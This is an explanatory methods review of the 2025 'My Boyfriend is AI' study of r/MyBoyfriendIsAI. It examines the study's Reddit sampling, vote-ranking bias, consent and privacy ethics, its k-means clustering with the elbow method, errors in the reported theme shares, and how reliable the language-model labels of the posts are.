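# How the 2025 "My Boyfriend is AI" study analysed r/MyBoyfriendIsAI: its data, its methods and what they can show

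## What was studied and how the posts were collected

r/MyBoyfriendIsAI is a community on the discussion website Reddit for people in romantic relationships with AI chatbots. Reddit calls a topic community of this kind a subreddit, and each one has its own rules and volunteer moderators. The first large computational analysis of this subreddit came from Pataranutaporn, Karny and colleagues (2025), in *My Boyfriend is AI*. Five of the six authors were at the MIT Media Lab and the sixth, Auren Liu, at Harvard-MIT Health Sciences and Technology. They collected 1,506 posts, grouped them into six themes, and had a large language model (an AI system trained on text, which can read a post and answer questions about it) label every post on 19 questions. They concluded that more people stumble into these relationships than go looking for them, and that far more posts report a benefit than a harm.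 Both conclusions depend on which 1,506 posts the authors had in front of them.

### Publication history

The authors put the paper on the preprint server arXiv on 14 September 2025 and posted a second version four days later. Its header names CHI, the main academic conference on human-computer interaction, which met in Barcelona in April 2026. But the identifier beside the conference's name is still the template's row of X's, so the header shows only where the authors hoped to publish. In *It's surprisingly easy to stumble into a relationship with an AI chatbot*, an article for MIT Technology Review, Williams reported that the paper was then in peer review.

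No peer-reviewed version of *My Boyfriend is AI* can be found. In July 2026 the Media Lab's publication page for the paper still carried only the abstract, with no venue, identifier or link to data. The authors planned to put an anonymised copy of the dataset on GitHub, a site for sharing code and data, once a venue accepted the paper, but the dataset can't be found either. They haven't clearly broken their promise, because it depended on acceptance. Without the dataset, an outsider who wants to check the sampling can rely only on the authors' description.

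### The community and its rules

A woman known as Ayrin created r/MyBoyfriendIsAI after falling for a ChatGPT persona called Leo in the summer of 2024, according to The Star's *She fell in love with ChatGPT. Then she ghosted it* (2026), a reprinted New York Times story. The subreddit had more than 27,000 members when Pataranutaporn and colleagues wrote their paper. Despite its name, it also welcomes people with AI girlfriends and non-binary companions.

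The community describes itself as "restricted", which on Reddit means that anyone can read but only approved users can post. Commenting can be limited too. *How I Found (Some) Empathy for the AI Boyfriend Community* (Institute for Family Studies, 2025) describes many posts that moderators had locked to all but vetted members. The data therefore contain little from hostile outsiders or from newcomers still waiting for approval. The moderators also admit only adults and forbid AI personas depicted as minors.

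Two further forum rules affect the text that the study analysed. First, members may not debate whether AI is sentient. One of the study's 19 questions is how far a poster treats the companion as human, and the model put only 1.3% of posts in the "fully human" category. That is roughly what one would expect under this rule, whatever members privately believe. Second, posts must be at least 95% human-written, except in designated threads. Without this rule, a researcher might measure ChatGPT's prose style instead of its users' experiences. Some chatbot prose may still be included, since the designated threads are exempt and members like to post introductions written by their companions. "My Boyfriend is AI" reports no check for such text, but it does warn that its results "must be interpreted within the context of these norms".

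### From Reddit to a spreadsheet

The authors collected the posts through Reddit's official API, an interface that lets software request posts in bulk. They retrieved what they call the top-ranked posts from December 2024 to August 2025, meaning those the API returns first when it sorts a community's posts by rank. They joined each post's title to its body text and saved the result in a spreadsheet file with the date, a pseudonymous user ID and some other attributes they do not list. This left 1,506 "valid" posts, but they say they retrieved 1,506 as well, so it is unclear whether they discarded any, or on what grounds.

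The study analysed only the text of posts. Although couple pictures are the largest of its six themes, a post made up of a portrait and a one-line title was analysed as the title alone. The sample also includes moderators' weekly threads and announcements, some of which the study quotes, so part of it is about running the community rather than anyone's relationship.

"My Boyfriend is AI" describes its posts as "top-ranked" but doesn't name the Reddit listing or the time period used, so anyone trying to repeat the collection wouldn't know which posts to request. Reddit's API documentation lists separate orderings for hot, new, rising, top and controversial posts. "Top-ranked" presumably means the top listing, which sorts by votes over a period the user chooses, from the past hour to all time.

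The sample size of 1,506 posts is also odd. Reddit's documentation allows at most 100 posts per request, and although software can request further batches, most listings contain at most 1,000 items, according to *ListingGenerator*, a documentation page for PRAW, a popular Python library for using Reddit's API. The researchers may have merged several listings and removed the duplicates, or collected posts on several dates. Either method would be legitimate, but the two would produce different samples. If they collected only once, at the end, the subreddit was about a year old by then, so the top posts of the past year and the top posts of all time would have been nearly the same. The other 500 or so posts would have had to come from another listing. The natural candidates are the past month's top posts, the hot posts and the new posts, all of which are weighted heavily towards August 2025.

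Reddit's API limits how far down any one list of posts a researcher can go, but it offers new and controversial posts as well as top-ranked ones. The authors are therefore not quite right to attribute their sample to API restrictions that "only allow access to top-ranked posts".

The paper's descriptions of its sample also differ. The posts are described as the "most viewed" in the abstract and the "most engaged-with" in a figure caption, but votes measure neither views nor engagement. A post that divides readers can draw many views and comments and still rank low in the top listing, because downvotes cancel upvotes. In another caption, the clustering is said to cover "posts and comments", while the methods section describes only the titles and bodies of posts. The caption is probably a mistake, but it matters because comments are where members answer, advise and contradict each other.

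Press coverage made it even less clear whose posts were studied. Tremayne-Pengelly, in *MIT Study Finds Chatbot Love Is Real—and It's Often Unintentional*, described the material as posts "from the more than 27,000 members". But the 1,506 posts came from at most 1,506 people, under 6% of the membership, and fewer if anyone posted more than once. The researchers kept the user IDs, so they could have counted the people who posted, but they don't report a count.

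Pataranutaporn and colleagues date the community's start to December 2024, but the Substack essay *r/MyBoyfriendIsAI* (2025) gives 1 August 2024, which fits better with Ayrin's story. December may be the date of the oldest post that made the ranking. If so, the sample misses the first four months because so few people were around to vote. This is a guess, but the dates in the study's spreadsheet would show whether it is right.

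### What a ranking by votes selects for

A post rises when many people see it and approve. In a community built for mutual support, that favours engagement announcements, funny pictures and moving testimony over accounts of ordinary days. The authors acknowledge that their sampling "may overrepresent popular or sensational experiences" at the expense of mundane or ambivalent ones. They add that the community's welcome for positive stories may tilt the sample towards favourable portrayals, and that the sample may miss people who had bad experiences and left.

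Once a post has gone viral, its score may reflect outside traffic as much as the members' own taste. The paper opens with one of the subreddit's most famous posts, in which a member announced that her chatbot, Kasper, had proposed after five months of dating. The paper presents the post as typical of "thousands of similar posts in online forums". Know Your Meme's */r/MyBoyfriendIsAI "I Said Yes" AI Engagement Post* dates it to 14 July 2025 and describes how screenshots spread across Reddit and Twitter that July and August.

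Besides the usual problem with sampling by popularity, the community's rapid growth distorts the sample in a way the authors do not discuss. According to the Substack essay, written around the community's first anniversary, membership was 15,000 and had almost doubled in the few days of writing. Pataranutaporn and colleagues give a figure above 27,000 only weeks later. If 2% of members upvote a post, it gets 20 votes when there are 1,000 members, 300 when there are 15,000 and 540 when there are 27,000. Ranking by raw votes therefore favours later posts even if the community's taste never changed.

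The latest posts in the sample came from an unusual month. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, the model behind many members' companions, with GPT-5, then brought the old model back after protests. Members wrote about grief, cold new personalities and attempts to rescue their companions. One of the six themes, coping with model updates and loss, covers 16.73% of the sample, or about 252 posts. These posts would suggest a chronic worry if they were spread evenly over the nine months, but a reaction to one event if most date from the last three weeks of August. The authors had the date of every post but published no distribution by month, so readers can't tell which is true.

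### Other ways to draw the sample

An alternative is to collect every post and comment. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) comes close, using more than 41,000 posts and comments from the same subreddit, along with a survey of 43 people and 13 interviews. This approach removes the popularity filter and includes the replies, but it takes much more work. Because the listing cap prevents researchers from paging back to the earliest posts, they must either have collected posts as they appeared or rely on someone else's archive. An archive may include posts that users have since deleted, which makes the data more complete but raises privacy problems. Even a full archive contains nothing from people who never posted.

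A random sample needs the same complete list to draw from, but after that it takes little work. Its main advantage is that researchers can calculate the margin of error. If 10% of 1,506 randomly chosen posts mentioned something, the true share among all posts would probably be within about 1.5 percentage points of that. Researchers can't calculate such a margin for top-ranked posts, however many they collect. But random posts would be duller to read and would include few examples of rare experiences. An experience found in 1% of posts would appear about 15 times.

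Stratifying the sample by month would deal with the August problem. Sampling equally from the nine months would give roughly 167 posts per month, enough to see whether talk of loss jumped when GPT-5 arrived. However, the margin of error on a 10% share within any one month would widen to about 4.5 percentage points, and the researcher would have to reweight the months before describing the community as a whole. That trade-off seems worthwhile for a subreddit that changed this fast. If any of the early months had fewer than 167 posts, the researcher could include them all.

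In *Technically Love*, Chang, Huh-Yoo and Razi (2026) instead searched several communities and collected 3,383 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2025 whose writers disclosed a romantic AI companion. They also tracked the topics over time. Romance is much less prominent in their results than in those of Pataranutaporn and colleagues. In their thematic breakdown of 3,292 posts, technical issues and platform governance together account for 57%, and intimate relationships for 6%. The two studies used different categories, so the percentages are not directly comparable, but the choice of communities plausibly explains some of the difference.

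Search terms also bias a sample towards people who use the expected words. In *Me and My Bot*, Fabes (2026) found that only 45% of 5,504 posts from eight companion communities concerned the poster's own relationship with a bot, even though the search terms favoured the language of attachment.

### The ethics of collecting them

Pataranutaporn and colleagues do not mention seeking consent from the people they quote. They say they followed the American Psychological Association's guidelines for research on the internet. They justify using the posts on the grounds that Reddit is a public forum whose users understand that others can see their posts, that usernames hide their real identities, and that public subreddits "carry no privacy expectations". They grant that users may not expect academics to study them, and they present their non-judgmental approach as a benefit to the community. They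 do not mention review by an ethics board in their section on ethics.

This is a common position in research on public posts, but it is hard to reconcile with the paper's own findings. The authors report that many members hide these relationships from family and friends because of the stigma. They then quote members word for word, including one who discloses borderline personality disorder and another who relies on a companion to hold off self-harm. Someone may be able to find the original posts by putting these quotes into a search engine. The engagement post is the clearest case, because Know Your Meme's page on it gives the poster's username. The figures reveal more than the quotes, since they include members' couple portraits, photographs of their rings, and the full text of a post in which a parent tells two children about an AI boyfriend. By that parent's account, one of the accompanying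 pictures was based on a photo of the parent.

Paraphrasing would have protected these people better, though it would have been somewhat less vivid. The planned dataset has the same problem on a larger scale, because removing the user IDs from 1,506 verbatim posts does not make them anonymous.

The subreddit's moderators complained in a post that "unapproved, behind-the-scenes outreach" undermines the safety they have built. Asking each poster privately might seem decent, but it would be close to what they objected to. "My Boyfriend is AI" quotes the post as evidence of how carefully the community protects itself. The quotation does not identify who was behind the outreach, and nothing suggests that it was this team. A researcher who took the complaint seriously would go to the moderators first. Pataranutaporn and colleagues do not say in their ethics section whether they did.

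## How the posts were grouped into six themes

Pataranutaporn and colleagues had software sort the 1,506 posts by similarity before anyone drew up a list of topics. They name Clio as their framework, a system Anthropic built to study how people use its chatbot, Claude, without having staff read the conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how a language model summarises each conversation, an algorithm groups similar summaries, and a second model titles the groups and arranges them in a hierarchy. The Reddit study keeps the grouping and titling but drops the summaries, so it measures similarity between the posts themselves.

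### From posts to points

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Treating the numbers as coordinates turns each post into a point, with similar posts close together. "My Boyfriend is AI" computed its embeddings with Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, a small open model from Alibaba.

"My Boyfriend is AI" reports 768 numbers per post, but this model's standard output is 1,024. Users can ask for shorter lists, so 768 is possible, though the paper doesn't mention shortening them. Clio's embedding model also produces 768 numbers, so the figure may have come from there by mistake. The themes probably don't depend on the length, but anyone repeating the work would need to know which length was used.

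Clio embeds an answer, at most two sentences long, to a question such as what the user was asking for overall, rather than the conversation itself. Changing the question changes which conversations are grouped together. Pataranutaporn and colleagues embedded whole posts, so two posts could land close together because of their subject, their tone or their format. The six themes do seem to mix subjects, such as grief over a model update, with kinds of post, such as "Meet my AI". A post in which a newcomer introduces a companion by describing how it survived the switch to GPT-5 would fit both of these themes. However, embedding whole posts avoids the errors that summaries can introduce. When Tamkin and colleagues checked 200 summaries by hand, 4% were inaccurate, mostly because the model had left out part of a long conversation.

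A space with 768 dimensions can't be viewed directly, so the authors used UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection) to draw a flat map of it. UMAP is designed to keep each point's nearest neighbours nearby, but it preserves larger distances less accurately. Two posts side by side on the map are probably similar, but the width of the gap between two clusters is a poor measure of how different they are.

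Pataranutaporn and colleagues say they made the map for visualisation, but they don't say whether they clustered the full embeddings or the map's two coordinates. Clio clustered the full embeddings and used the map only for display. The difference matters because the authors point to "distinct boundaries between each cluster" in their picture. Clean boundaries would be modest evidence that the groups are real if the clustering used the full embeddings. If it used the map's coordinates, the boundaries would be clean even if the points formed no natural groups, because the usual algorithm assigns each point to its nearest centre.

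### Choosing the number of clusters

The usual algorithm is k-means. The authors don't name the one they used, but k-means is a safe guess because they calculated the quantity it is designed to minimise, cited an introduction to k-means for choosing the number of clusters, and Clio uses it too. The researcher first picks a number of clusters, K, and the algorithm places K centres among the points. It then assigns each point to its nearest centre and moves each centre to the average position of its points, repeating these two steps until nothing changes. It returns K clusters even if the data contain no distinct groups.

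The authors used the elbow method to choose K, the number of clusters. For each K from 3 to 20, they calculated the within-cluster sum of squares, W(K), by squaring every post's distance to the centre of its cluster and adding up the results. A low W means tight clusters. But the lowest achievable W keeps falling as K rises, and reaches zero when every post is its own cluster, so K can't be chosen simply by minimising W. The elbow method instead uses the K at which the curve of W against K bends, after which adding clusters reduces W only slightly.

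The authors located the bend by "second-derivative analysis". For whole numbers this normally means calculating

W(K−1) − 2W(K) + W(K+1)

and choosing the K that gives the largest result. The formula measures how much more the latest cluster helped than the next one would. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| K | W(K) | Second difference |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1000 | – |
| 5 | 900 | 20 |
| 6 | 820 | 60 |
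| 7 | 800 | 5 |
| 8 | 785 | – |

W falls by 80 when the number of clusters rises from five to six, but by only 20 when it rises from six to seven. The difference between these two drops, 60, is the largest in the table, so K = 6.

A small change in W can change the number of clusters the rule picks. K-means starts from randomly placed centres, so it can settle on a different solution, with a different W, each time. Suppose a run had given 835 instead of 820 at K = 6, an increase of less than 2%. The second differences would then be 35, 30 and 20, and the rule would pick five clusters. Pataranutaporn and colleagues don't report their values of W, how many random starts they used, or whether a second run also gave six. They could easily have checked how stable the clusters were by repeating the clustering with different random seeds and counting how often two posts that shared a cluster the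 first time shared one again.

Schubert (2022), in *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means*, criticises the elbow method more generally. He tested eight automated versions of it on artificial data. They did well on three clearly separated clusters, but found between four and six clusters in evenly scattered points that had none. He argues that the curve looks much the same whatever the data, and that reviewers should probably reject conclusions that rest on a K chosen this way.

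Not all of his objections apply to the second-difference rule. For example, he complains that many versions give a different answer when someone rescales the data, but this one doesn't. However, the rule always gives a number of clusters, even when the data have none. On structureless data, W typically falls in a smooth curve that is steepest at the start, so the rule would pick the smallest K it can, which is four here because the formula needs a value of W on each side. The study got six, which suggests either a real bend in the curve or the kind of noise in the example above. We can't tell which without the values of W.

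Schubert recommends three alternatives:

- The variance-ratio criterion divides the spread between clusters by the spread within them, adjusting both for the number of clusters.
- The Bayesian information criterion rewards a close fit and charges a penalty for each extra cluster.
- The gap statistic compares W with what the same algorithm achieves on random data.

None of these criteria is foolproof. In Schubert's own tests, the gap statistic also found clusters in the evenly scattered points. He thinks there is no single best K, and that several groupings may each be interesting. Even so, agreement between two of these criteria would have supported the choice of K better than one elbow did. "My Boyfriend is AI" claims "a multi-method approach" to choosing K, but the elbow method is the only one it describes.

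The ranking of the themes depends on the number of clusters, K. "My Boyfriend is AI" states in its abstract that couple pictures and ChatGPT talk dominate the discourse, so the choice of K matters more than it would if the themes were only a way to organise the reading. The picture theme leads the ChatGPT theme by 23 posts. With seven clusters, the picture posts might have split into two themes, each smaller than the ChatGPT theme.

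### Sub-themes and titles

"My Boyfriend is AI" then repeated the elbow method inside each theme to find sub-themes. Clio instead makes many small clusters first and then groups them under broader headings. The drawback of starting with broad themes is that a post put in the wrong one at the first split stays there. For example, the picture theme has a sub-theme built largely around the moderators' weekly picture-sharing threads, which might have fitted just as well under community support.

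For each theme and sub-theme, the authors sent a sample of "representative" posts to Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from Anthropic. The model returned a title, a summary and three to six keywords, which human researchers then reviewed. The authors don't say how many posts they sent, what made a post representative, how many people reviewed the results or how many titles they changed. Without that last number, it's unclear whether the themes mostly reflect the researchers' reading of the posts or Claude's.

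Clio gives its titling model 50 summaries from inside a cluster and 50 from just outside it, and prompts it for a title that distinguishes the two sets. Pataranutaporn and colleagues don't describe a comparison like this, and some of their examples from other themes would also fit the theme about updates and loss. In the ChatGPT theme, a user mourns a companion whose memory vanished after a glitch, and in the romance theme, another describes a crushing week without GPT-4o.

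The study also leaves out Clio's tests and its privacy safeguards, such as discarding any cluster that comes from too few accounts. To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues reviewed 5,904 assignments by hand and found that about 3% of the conversations in a cluster didn't clearly belong there. They also generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics, and Clio's clusters put 94% of them in the right category. Those results don't show that the Reddit themes are accurate, because the study used a different embedding model, didn't summarise the posts first and split them from the top down. A small version of the manual check would have been easy, since reading 30 posts from each theme and counting the misfits would have meant reading only 180 posts.

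### The six themes and their arithmetic

The authors report each theme as a percentage. Multiplying by 1,506 gives the number of posts:

| Theme | Share | Posts | Largest sub-theme (posts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Couple photos and visual sharing | 19.85% | 299 | Collaborative portraits (117) |
| ChatGPT-specific relationship discussions | 18.33% | 276 | Emotional feedback and labour (87) |
| Dating, romance and intimate experiences | 17.00% | 256 | Emotional connection with AI (82) |
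| Coping with model updates and loss | 16.73% | 252 | Rupture and bereavement (68) |
| "Meet my AI" introductions | 16.47% | 248 | None reported |
| Community support and bonding | 11.62% | 175 | Collective identity (62) |

The counts add up to 1,506, so each post went into only one theme, though "My Boyfriend is AI" says that many discussions touch on several. A theme's share is therefore the share of posts closest to its centre, which can be far lower than the share that discuss its subject. For example, a language model later labelled every post and found ChatGPT or its maker, OpenAI, in 36.7% of them, twice the share in the ChatGPT theme. Many of the other posts that mention them are presumably in the theme about updates and loss, where the lost model was usually a ChatGPT model.

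The sub-theme percentages are even easier to misread, because they are shares of a theme but are sometimes described as shares of all discussions. "My Boyfriend is AI" describes collaborative portraits as 39.13% "of all discussions", although the whole picture theme is only 19.85%. Collaborative portraits are 117 of the theme's 299 posts, or 7.8% of the sample. Other errors are harder to notice because the figures look plausible. Therapeutic use "comprises" 23.44% of all discussions in the paper's wording, which someone could quote as nearly a quarter of the community's conversation, but it is 60 posts, or 4.0% of the sample. The paper also describes experiences of rupture after updates as 26.98% and says they "dominate community discussions", but they account for 68 posts, or 4.5% of the sample.

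The theme about updates and loss contains a second error. Its six reported shares add up to about 122%. Overlap between sub-themes is unlikely to explain this, because the shares add up to 100% in every other theme with sub-themes. A more likely explanation is that 22.22% was reported twice by mistake. It appears once for companions whose personality drifts between updates and once for users' strategies for preserving a companion. If it is counted only once, the sub-themes have 52, 56, 68, 53 and 23 posts, which add up to exactly 252, the theme's total. So there were probably five sub-themes, and one figure was given for two descriptions. Readers can't tell which description the 56 posts belong to.

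The software read only text, so it formed the picture theme from posts whose words were about images. A couple portrait titled "Happy Sunday from the two of us" could have ended up under romance or introductions, while a post about wanting a companion's face on a mug could count as visual sharing with no image attached. The true number of picture posts might therefore be higher or lower than 299. The authors could have found it by counting the posts that came with an image.

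### A similar analysis of other communities

One way to judge the themes is to check whether a different team found similar ones in different posts. *Technically Love* allows that comparison. It uses posts from 24 subreddits, which don't include r/MyBoyfriendIsAI. Half of the posts come from r/replika and a third from r/CharacterAI, communities for two commercial chatbot services.

Its authors spent most of their effort on filtering. They began with nearly 1.4 million posts from 60 subreddits and removed those that were empty, very short or largely not in English. Keyword searches narrowed the rest to 709 posts in which the writer disclosed a romance with an AI. They read 142 of these and found them all relevant. They then searched the full collection for phrasings typical of the 709, which produced 14,904 candidates. From these they kept the 3,383 posts in which an expression such as "my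 AI partner" or "I talk to" appeared within 80 characters of a term for a companion. This strict filter makes it likely that the posts are about the writer's own relationship, but it misses people who describe one in unexpected words.

They grouped the posts with BERTopic, a topic-modelling tool, using Clio's embedding model and k-means. They chose 29 topics based on coherence, a score for how well a topic's typical words belong together. Their choice also looks sensitive to small changes, since coherence was 0.759 with 29 topics and 0.69 with 30. But they published the scores and settings, including 20 random starts, so readers can see this sensitivity. Three reviewers independently named the topics after reading a tenth of the posts in each. Their agreement was 0.83 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They also discarded a cluster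 of 91 posts that made no sense as a topic. Pataranutaporn and colleagues report no such cluster, and it would be a little surprising if all 1,506 of their posts fit clearly into a theme.

The remaining 28 topics fall into five groups: technical issues, platform governance, intimate relationships, risky or unwanted bot behaviour (20% of posts), and users' behaviour and its personal consequences (17%). As with the six themes, each post can belong to only one group, which the authors list as a limitation.

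In both studies, people try to keep a companion working, complain that an update changed its personality, make pictures of it and describe falling in love. The proportions differ, though. Two topics about avatars and generated images make up 5.8% of the posts in *Technically Love*, while couple pictures make up 19.85% in r/MyBoyfriendIsAI. Introductions and mutual support have no topic of their own in *Technically Love*. This makes sense if those two themes reflect what members do in a support community more than what AI relationships are like in general.

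The comparison with *Technically Love* most strengthens the evidence for the theme of distress over updates. In r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, that distress might be largely a reaction to GPT-5's release in August 2025. But the posts in *Technically Love* run from 2017 to 12 August 2025, days after the release, and most concern companions unrelated to ChatGPT. Their writers were already mourning partners changed by an update. The theme is therefore very unlikely to be a product of one month or one clustering run, though its 16.73% share may be.

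## How a language model labelled each post

The clustering gave each post a single theme. For the second half of their analysis, Pataranutaporn and colleagues wanted to record several facts about each post, such as which chatbot it mentions and whether the writer reports a benefit. They had Claude Sonnet 4, which also titled the clusters, answer 19 questions, which they call classifiers, about each post. Both of the paper's main conclusions depend on these answers.

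### The 19 questions

The authors based the questions on their six themes and on earlier research into AI companions. They sorted them into five groups:

| Group | Questions |
|---|---|
| Content | Post type, emotional tone, key themes, sentiment score |
| Platform | AI platforms used, use of several platforms, technical features discussed |
| Relationship | Primary need, relationship stage, signs of attachment, how human the companion seems, usage patterns, future plans |
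| Social context | Human relationships, social dynamics in the community |
| Impact | Benefits, concerns, potential harms, overall risk |

Single-choice questions, such as emotional tone, allow one answer per post. Multiple-choice questions, such as potential harms, allow several.

This list doesn't match the results. Seven questions with reported results are missing from it, at least under a recognisable name. Two of them produced the headline findings, on how people first came to use an AI companion and whether the companion had been a net benefit or a net harm in their lives. Some listed questions, such as post type and signs of attachment, have no reported results. The authors may have renamed some questions or asked more than 19, so it's unclear whether their reliability check covered the two questions behind the headline findings.

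### From a post to its labels

Each request to Claude contained the post's title and body, instructions for each question, and a requirement to answer in JSON, a text format that software can read. If a request failed because of a technical error, the software tried again, up to three attempts. Here is an invented post:

> I only downloaded ChatGPT to fix my CV. Eight months later an update made Theo forget my name, and I cried on the bus. I've rewritten his instructions twice and he's almost himself again.

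For three of the questions, Claude might return something like this (the field names are invented too):

```
{
  "relationship_stage": "more than six months",
  "technical_features": ["memory", "customisation"],
  "potential_harms": ["emotional dependency"]
}
```

The first answer follows almost directly from the words "eight months". The second is harder, because a forgotten name could count as a memory problem, a glitch or both. The third is a judgement about a stranger, because crying on the bus might be a sign of dependency or an ordinary reaction to a bad day. Another careful reader could have answered "none", which would have put the post among the 71.0% labelled with no harm instead of the 9.5% labelled with emotional dependency. The authors call their overall risk ratings an "objective risk assessment", but those ratings are also judgements of this kind.

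The description suggests that one request covered all the questions. If so, the answers may have influenced each other. A model that has just recorded "emotional dependency" under harms may be more likely to give the post a higher risk rating, so the two results wouldn't be independent evidence.

### The missing prompts

Pataranutaporn and colleagues twice refer readers to an appendix for their full prompts, but the paper they posted ends after the references. The Media Lab's page for the paper doesn't include them either.

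Without the instructions given to Claude, nobody outside the team can tell whether it had to find an explicit statement of harm or could infer harm from the tone. They also can't tell how the instructions defined "net harm", or how Claude was supposed to label a post that described both relief from depression and a damaged marriage.

The answer options matter as much as the instructions. Some can be partly reconstructed from the results, and not all of these are well designed. For example, the "low-medium" risk level describes users who are aware of problems but struggling to address them. This combines a problem's severity with the user's awareness of it, so it's unclear which level fits someone who has a serious problem but isn't aware of it. The full wording of the options might resolve this.

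### The check with a second model

The authors checked the labels in one way, by giving the same task to GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, and comparing its answers with Claude's. They report an average Spearman correlation of 0.516 for single-choice questions and an average Jaccard similarity of 0.506 for multiple-choice questions, and they call both moderate.

Spearman's correlation ranks each model's answers from lowest to highest, then calculates the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. A result of 1 means that both models put the posts in the same order, 0 means that the orders are unrelated, and −1 means that one order is the reverse of the other. This suits a question like overall risk, whose answers run from low to high, but a high correlation doesn't mean that the models gave the same answers. If GPT-5-nano rated every post exactly one level riskier than Claude did,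 the correlation would still be 1.

When a question's answers have no natural order, the correlation between two models' labels depends on which number each answer gets. Suppose Claude labels the primary need in three posts as romance, fun and support, while GPT-5-nano labels them fun, romance and support. If romance is 1, fun is 2 and support is 3, the correlation is 0.5. If fun is 3 and support is 2 instead, the same labels give a correlation of −1. At least some of the single-choice questions probably have unordered answers, and the authors don't explain how they numbered them.

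Jaccard similarity suits multiple-choice questions better. It divides the number of answers both models chose by the number that either chose. If Claude labels the post about Theo {memory, customisation} and GPT-5-nano labels it {memory, glitches}, they share one answer out of three, so the similarity is 1/3. However, an average of about 0.5 can arise in different ways. The models might share roughly half their answers on every post. Or they might both answer "none" on half the posts and share no answers on the rest, in which case they would never have agreed on an actual harm.

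Cohen's kappa deals with this problem for single answers by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models label each post by whether it mentions a harm. They agree on 80% of posts, and each labels 75% of all posts "none". If they labelled at random at those rates, both would choose "none" on 0.75 × 0.75 of the posts and both would report a harm on 0.25 × 0.25, so they would agree on 62.5% by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is then (0.80 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625), or about 0.47. "My Boyfriend is AI" reports neither kappa nor the raw agreement needed to calculate it.

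"My Boyfriend is AI" also reports only averages. If half the single-choice questions had a correlation of 0.80 and the other half 0.23, the average would still be about 0.516. Identifying the chatbot in a post is presumably easier for both models than judging its net effect on someone's life. A table listing the correlation for each question would have shown which results to trust, and the authors must have had the numbers to make one.

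Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the labels were right, because two models can misread a joke in the same way. Nor do the middling scores mean that Claude was wrong half the time, since many of the disagreements may be mistakes by GPT-5-nano, the smallest GPT-5 model. To find out how often Claude was wrong, the authors needed posts labelled by trained people, and they report none.

### Whether earlier validation carries over

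Pataranutaporn and colleagues defend their method by noting that earlier research had validated the use of a single language model to classify text, and they cite three works. One is Clio, whose tests mostly concerned summaries and clusters. The other two are 2025 studies of how people use chatbots and how that use affects them, and both share authors with this paper. None of the three studied Reddit posts, where people describe a relationship to an audience. Good results in those works would make it plausible that a model can do this sort of classification, but they wouldn't show that it answered this study's particular questions accurately.

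In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) show how much the task affects the risk of drawing a wrong conclusion from a model's labels. They had 18 models do 37 labelling tasks from published social science datasets, then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, once with the original labels and once with the models' labels. Even the most capable models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time. The risk ranged from 5% for detecting humour to more than 65% for some models classifying ideology or the framing of an issue.

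"My Boyfriend is AI" mostly reports simple shares and doesn't test hypotheses of this kind, so the 31% isn't an estimate of its error. Baumann and colleagues also used models somewhat older than Claude Sonnet 4. On the other hand, they removed texts on which the human annotators disagreed, which made the task easier than labelling every post in a real community.

One of their results makes the missing prompts less of a concern. Choices about how to write the prompt accounted for less than 1% of the variation they could explain in the risk of error, while the task accounted for 21%. But their prompts for a given task all asked for the same categories. Redefining "net harm" would be a bigger change than rewording a question, and readers of the Reddit study don't have the definition it used.

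The study did little to validate its labels, but that is not unusual in the field. In the same paper's literature review, 85 of 93 papers recommended language models for labelling text, and 48 of those ignored validation altogether.

### How small errors distort rare answers

Claude labelled 3.0% of posts, about 45, as reporting net harm. Suppose it recognises 80% of the posts that really do report net harm (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 98% of those that don't (its specificity). These rates are assumptions chosen for illustration, not estimates for this study. If p is the true share, then

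0.030 = 0.80p + 0.02(1 − p)

which gives p ≈ 0.013, or 1.3%. That's about 19 posts. Claude would have caught 15 of them and raised 30 false alarms, because even 2% of nearly 1,500 other posts is a large number beside 19.

The model could also have undercounted. A more cautious model might miss half the real cases but wrongly flag only 0.5% of the other posts. The published 3.0% would then imply a true share of 5.1%, or about 76 posts. So the true share could be four times as high under one plausible set of error rates as under another.

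Labelling errors affect the figures for common answers less. "My Boyfriend is AI" reports net benefit in 25.4% of posts, and applying the first set of error rates would raise that to 30%. Benefits would outnumber harms by a wide margin under either set, provided the same rates applied to both labels.

Fewer labelling mistakes would undo the finding that relationships more often begin unintentionally than intentionally. Claude labelled 10.2% of posts as describing an unintentional start and 6.5% an intentional one, or about 154 posts against 98. If 28 of the 154 actually described intentional starts, and Claude made no mistakes in the other direction, the two groups would be equal. It is unknown whether Claude made that many mistakes, but someone could find out by reading the 252 posts.

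### Checking the labels against people

The sample was small enough that people could have labelled the posts by hand for the most important questions. At a minute per post, one person would need about 25 hours to answer one question for all 1,506 posts.

Checking a sample and correcting the total would take less work. A hundred random posts would be a poor sample for net harm, since only about three would carry that label. It would be better to check all 45 flagged posts and, say, 300 of the remaining 1,461. If the coders confirmed 15 of the 45 and found one missed case among the 300, they could estimate about five missed cases in the whole remainder, for a corrected total of 20 posts, or 1.3%. This correction would be rough, because one case in 300 is compatible with anything from almost no missed posts to about 27, but it would give readers a range.

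Baumann and colleagues tested two more elaborate corrections for statistical models that use machine-made labels, design-based supervised learning and confidence-driven inference. Both use a human-coded subset to correct for the language model's errors. They brought false positives down to the intended rate, but increased the rate of missed real effects by up to 60 percentage points. Analysing 100 human labels alone gave a false positive rate of around 10%, compared with 30–40% for mixing human and model labels without a correction.

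Another approach is to test whether a model is good enough to replace a human coder. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) introduced a procedure that leaves out one human coder at a time and checks whether the model agrees with the remaining coders about as well as that person does. This standard is fair because people also disagree about emotional posts. The drawback is that the same people must label every item in the test.

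*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removed that requirement. The test draws at least three human labels for each item, swaps one for the model's label and measures how much agreement changes. It repeats this on many resampled versions of the data. The model passes if the evidence is strong enough to rule out an increase in disagreement above a small margin, 10% by default. Across 20 datasets, 18 models passed in 71 of 201 combinations with the default prompting method, and in 95 with the best method for each model. The task again had the largest effect on the results.

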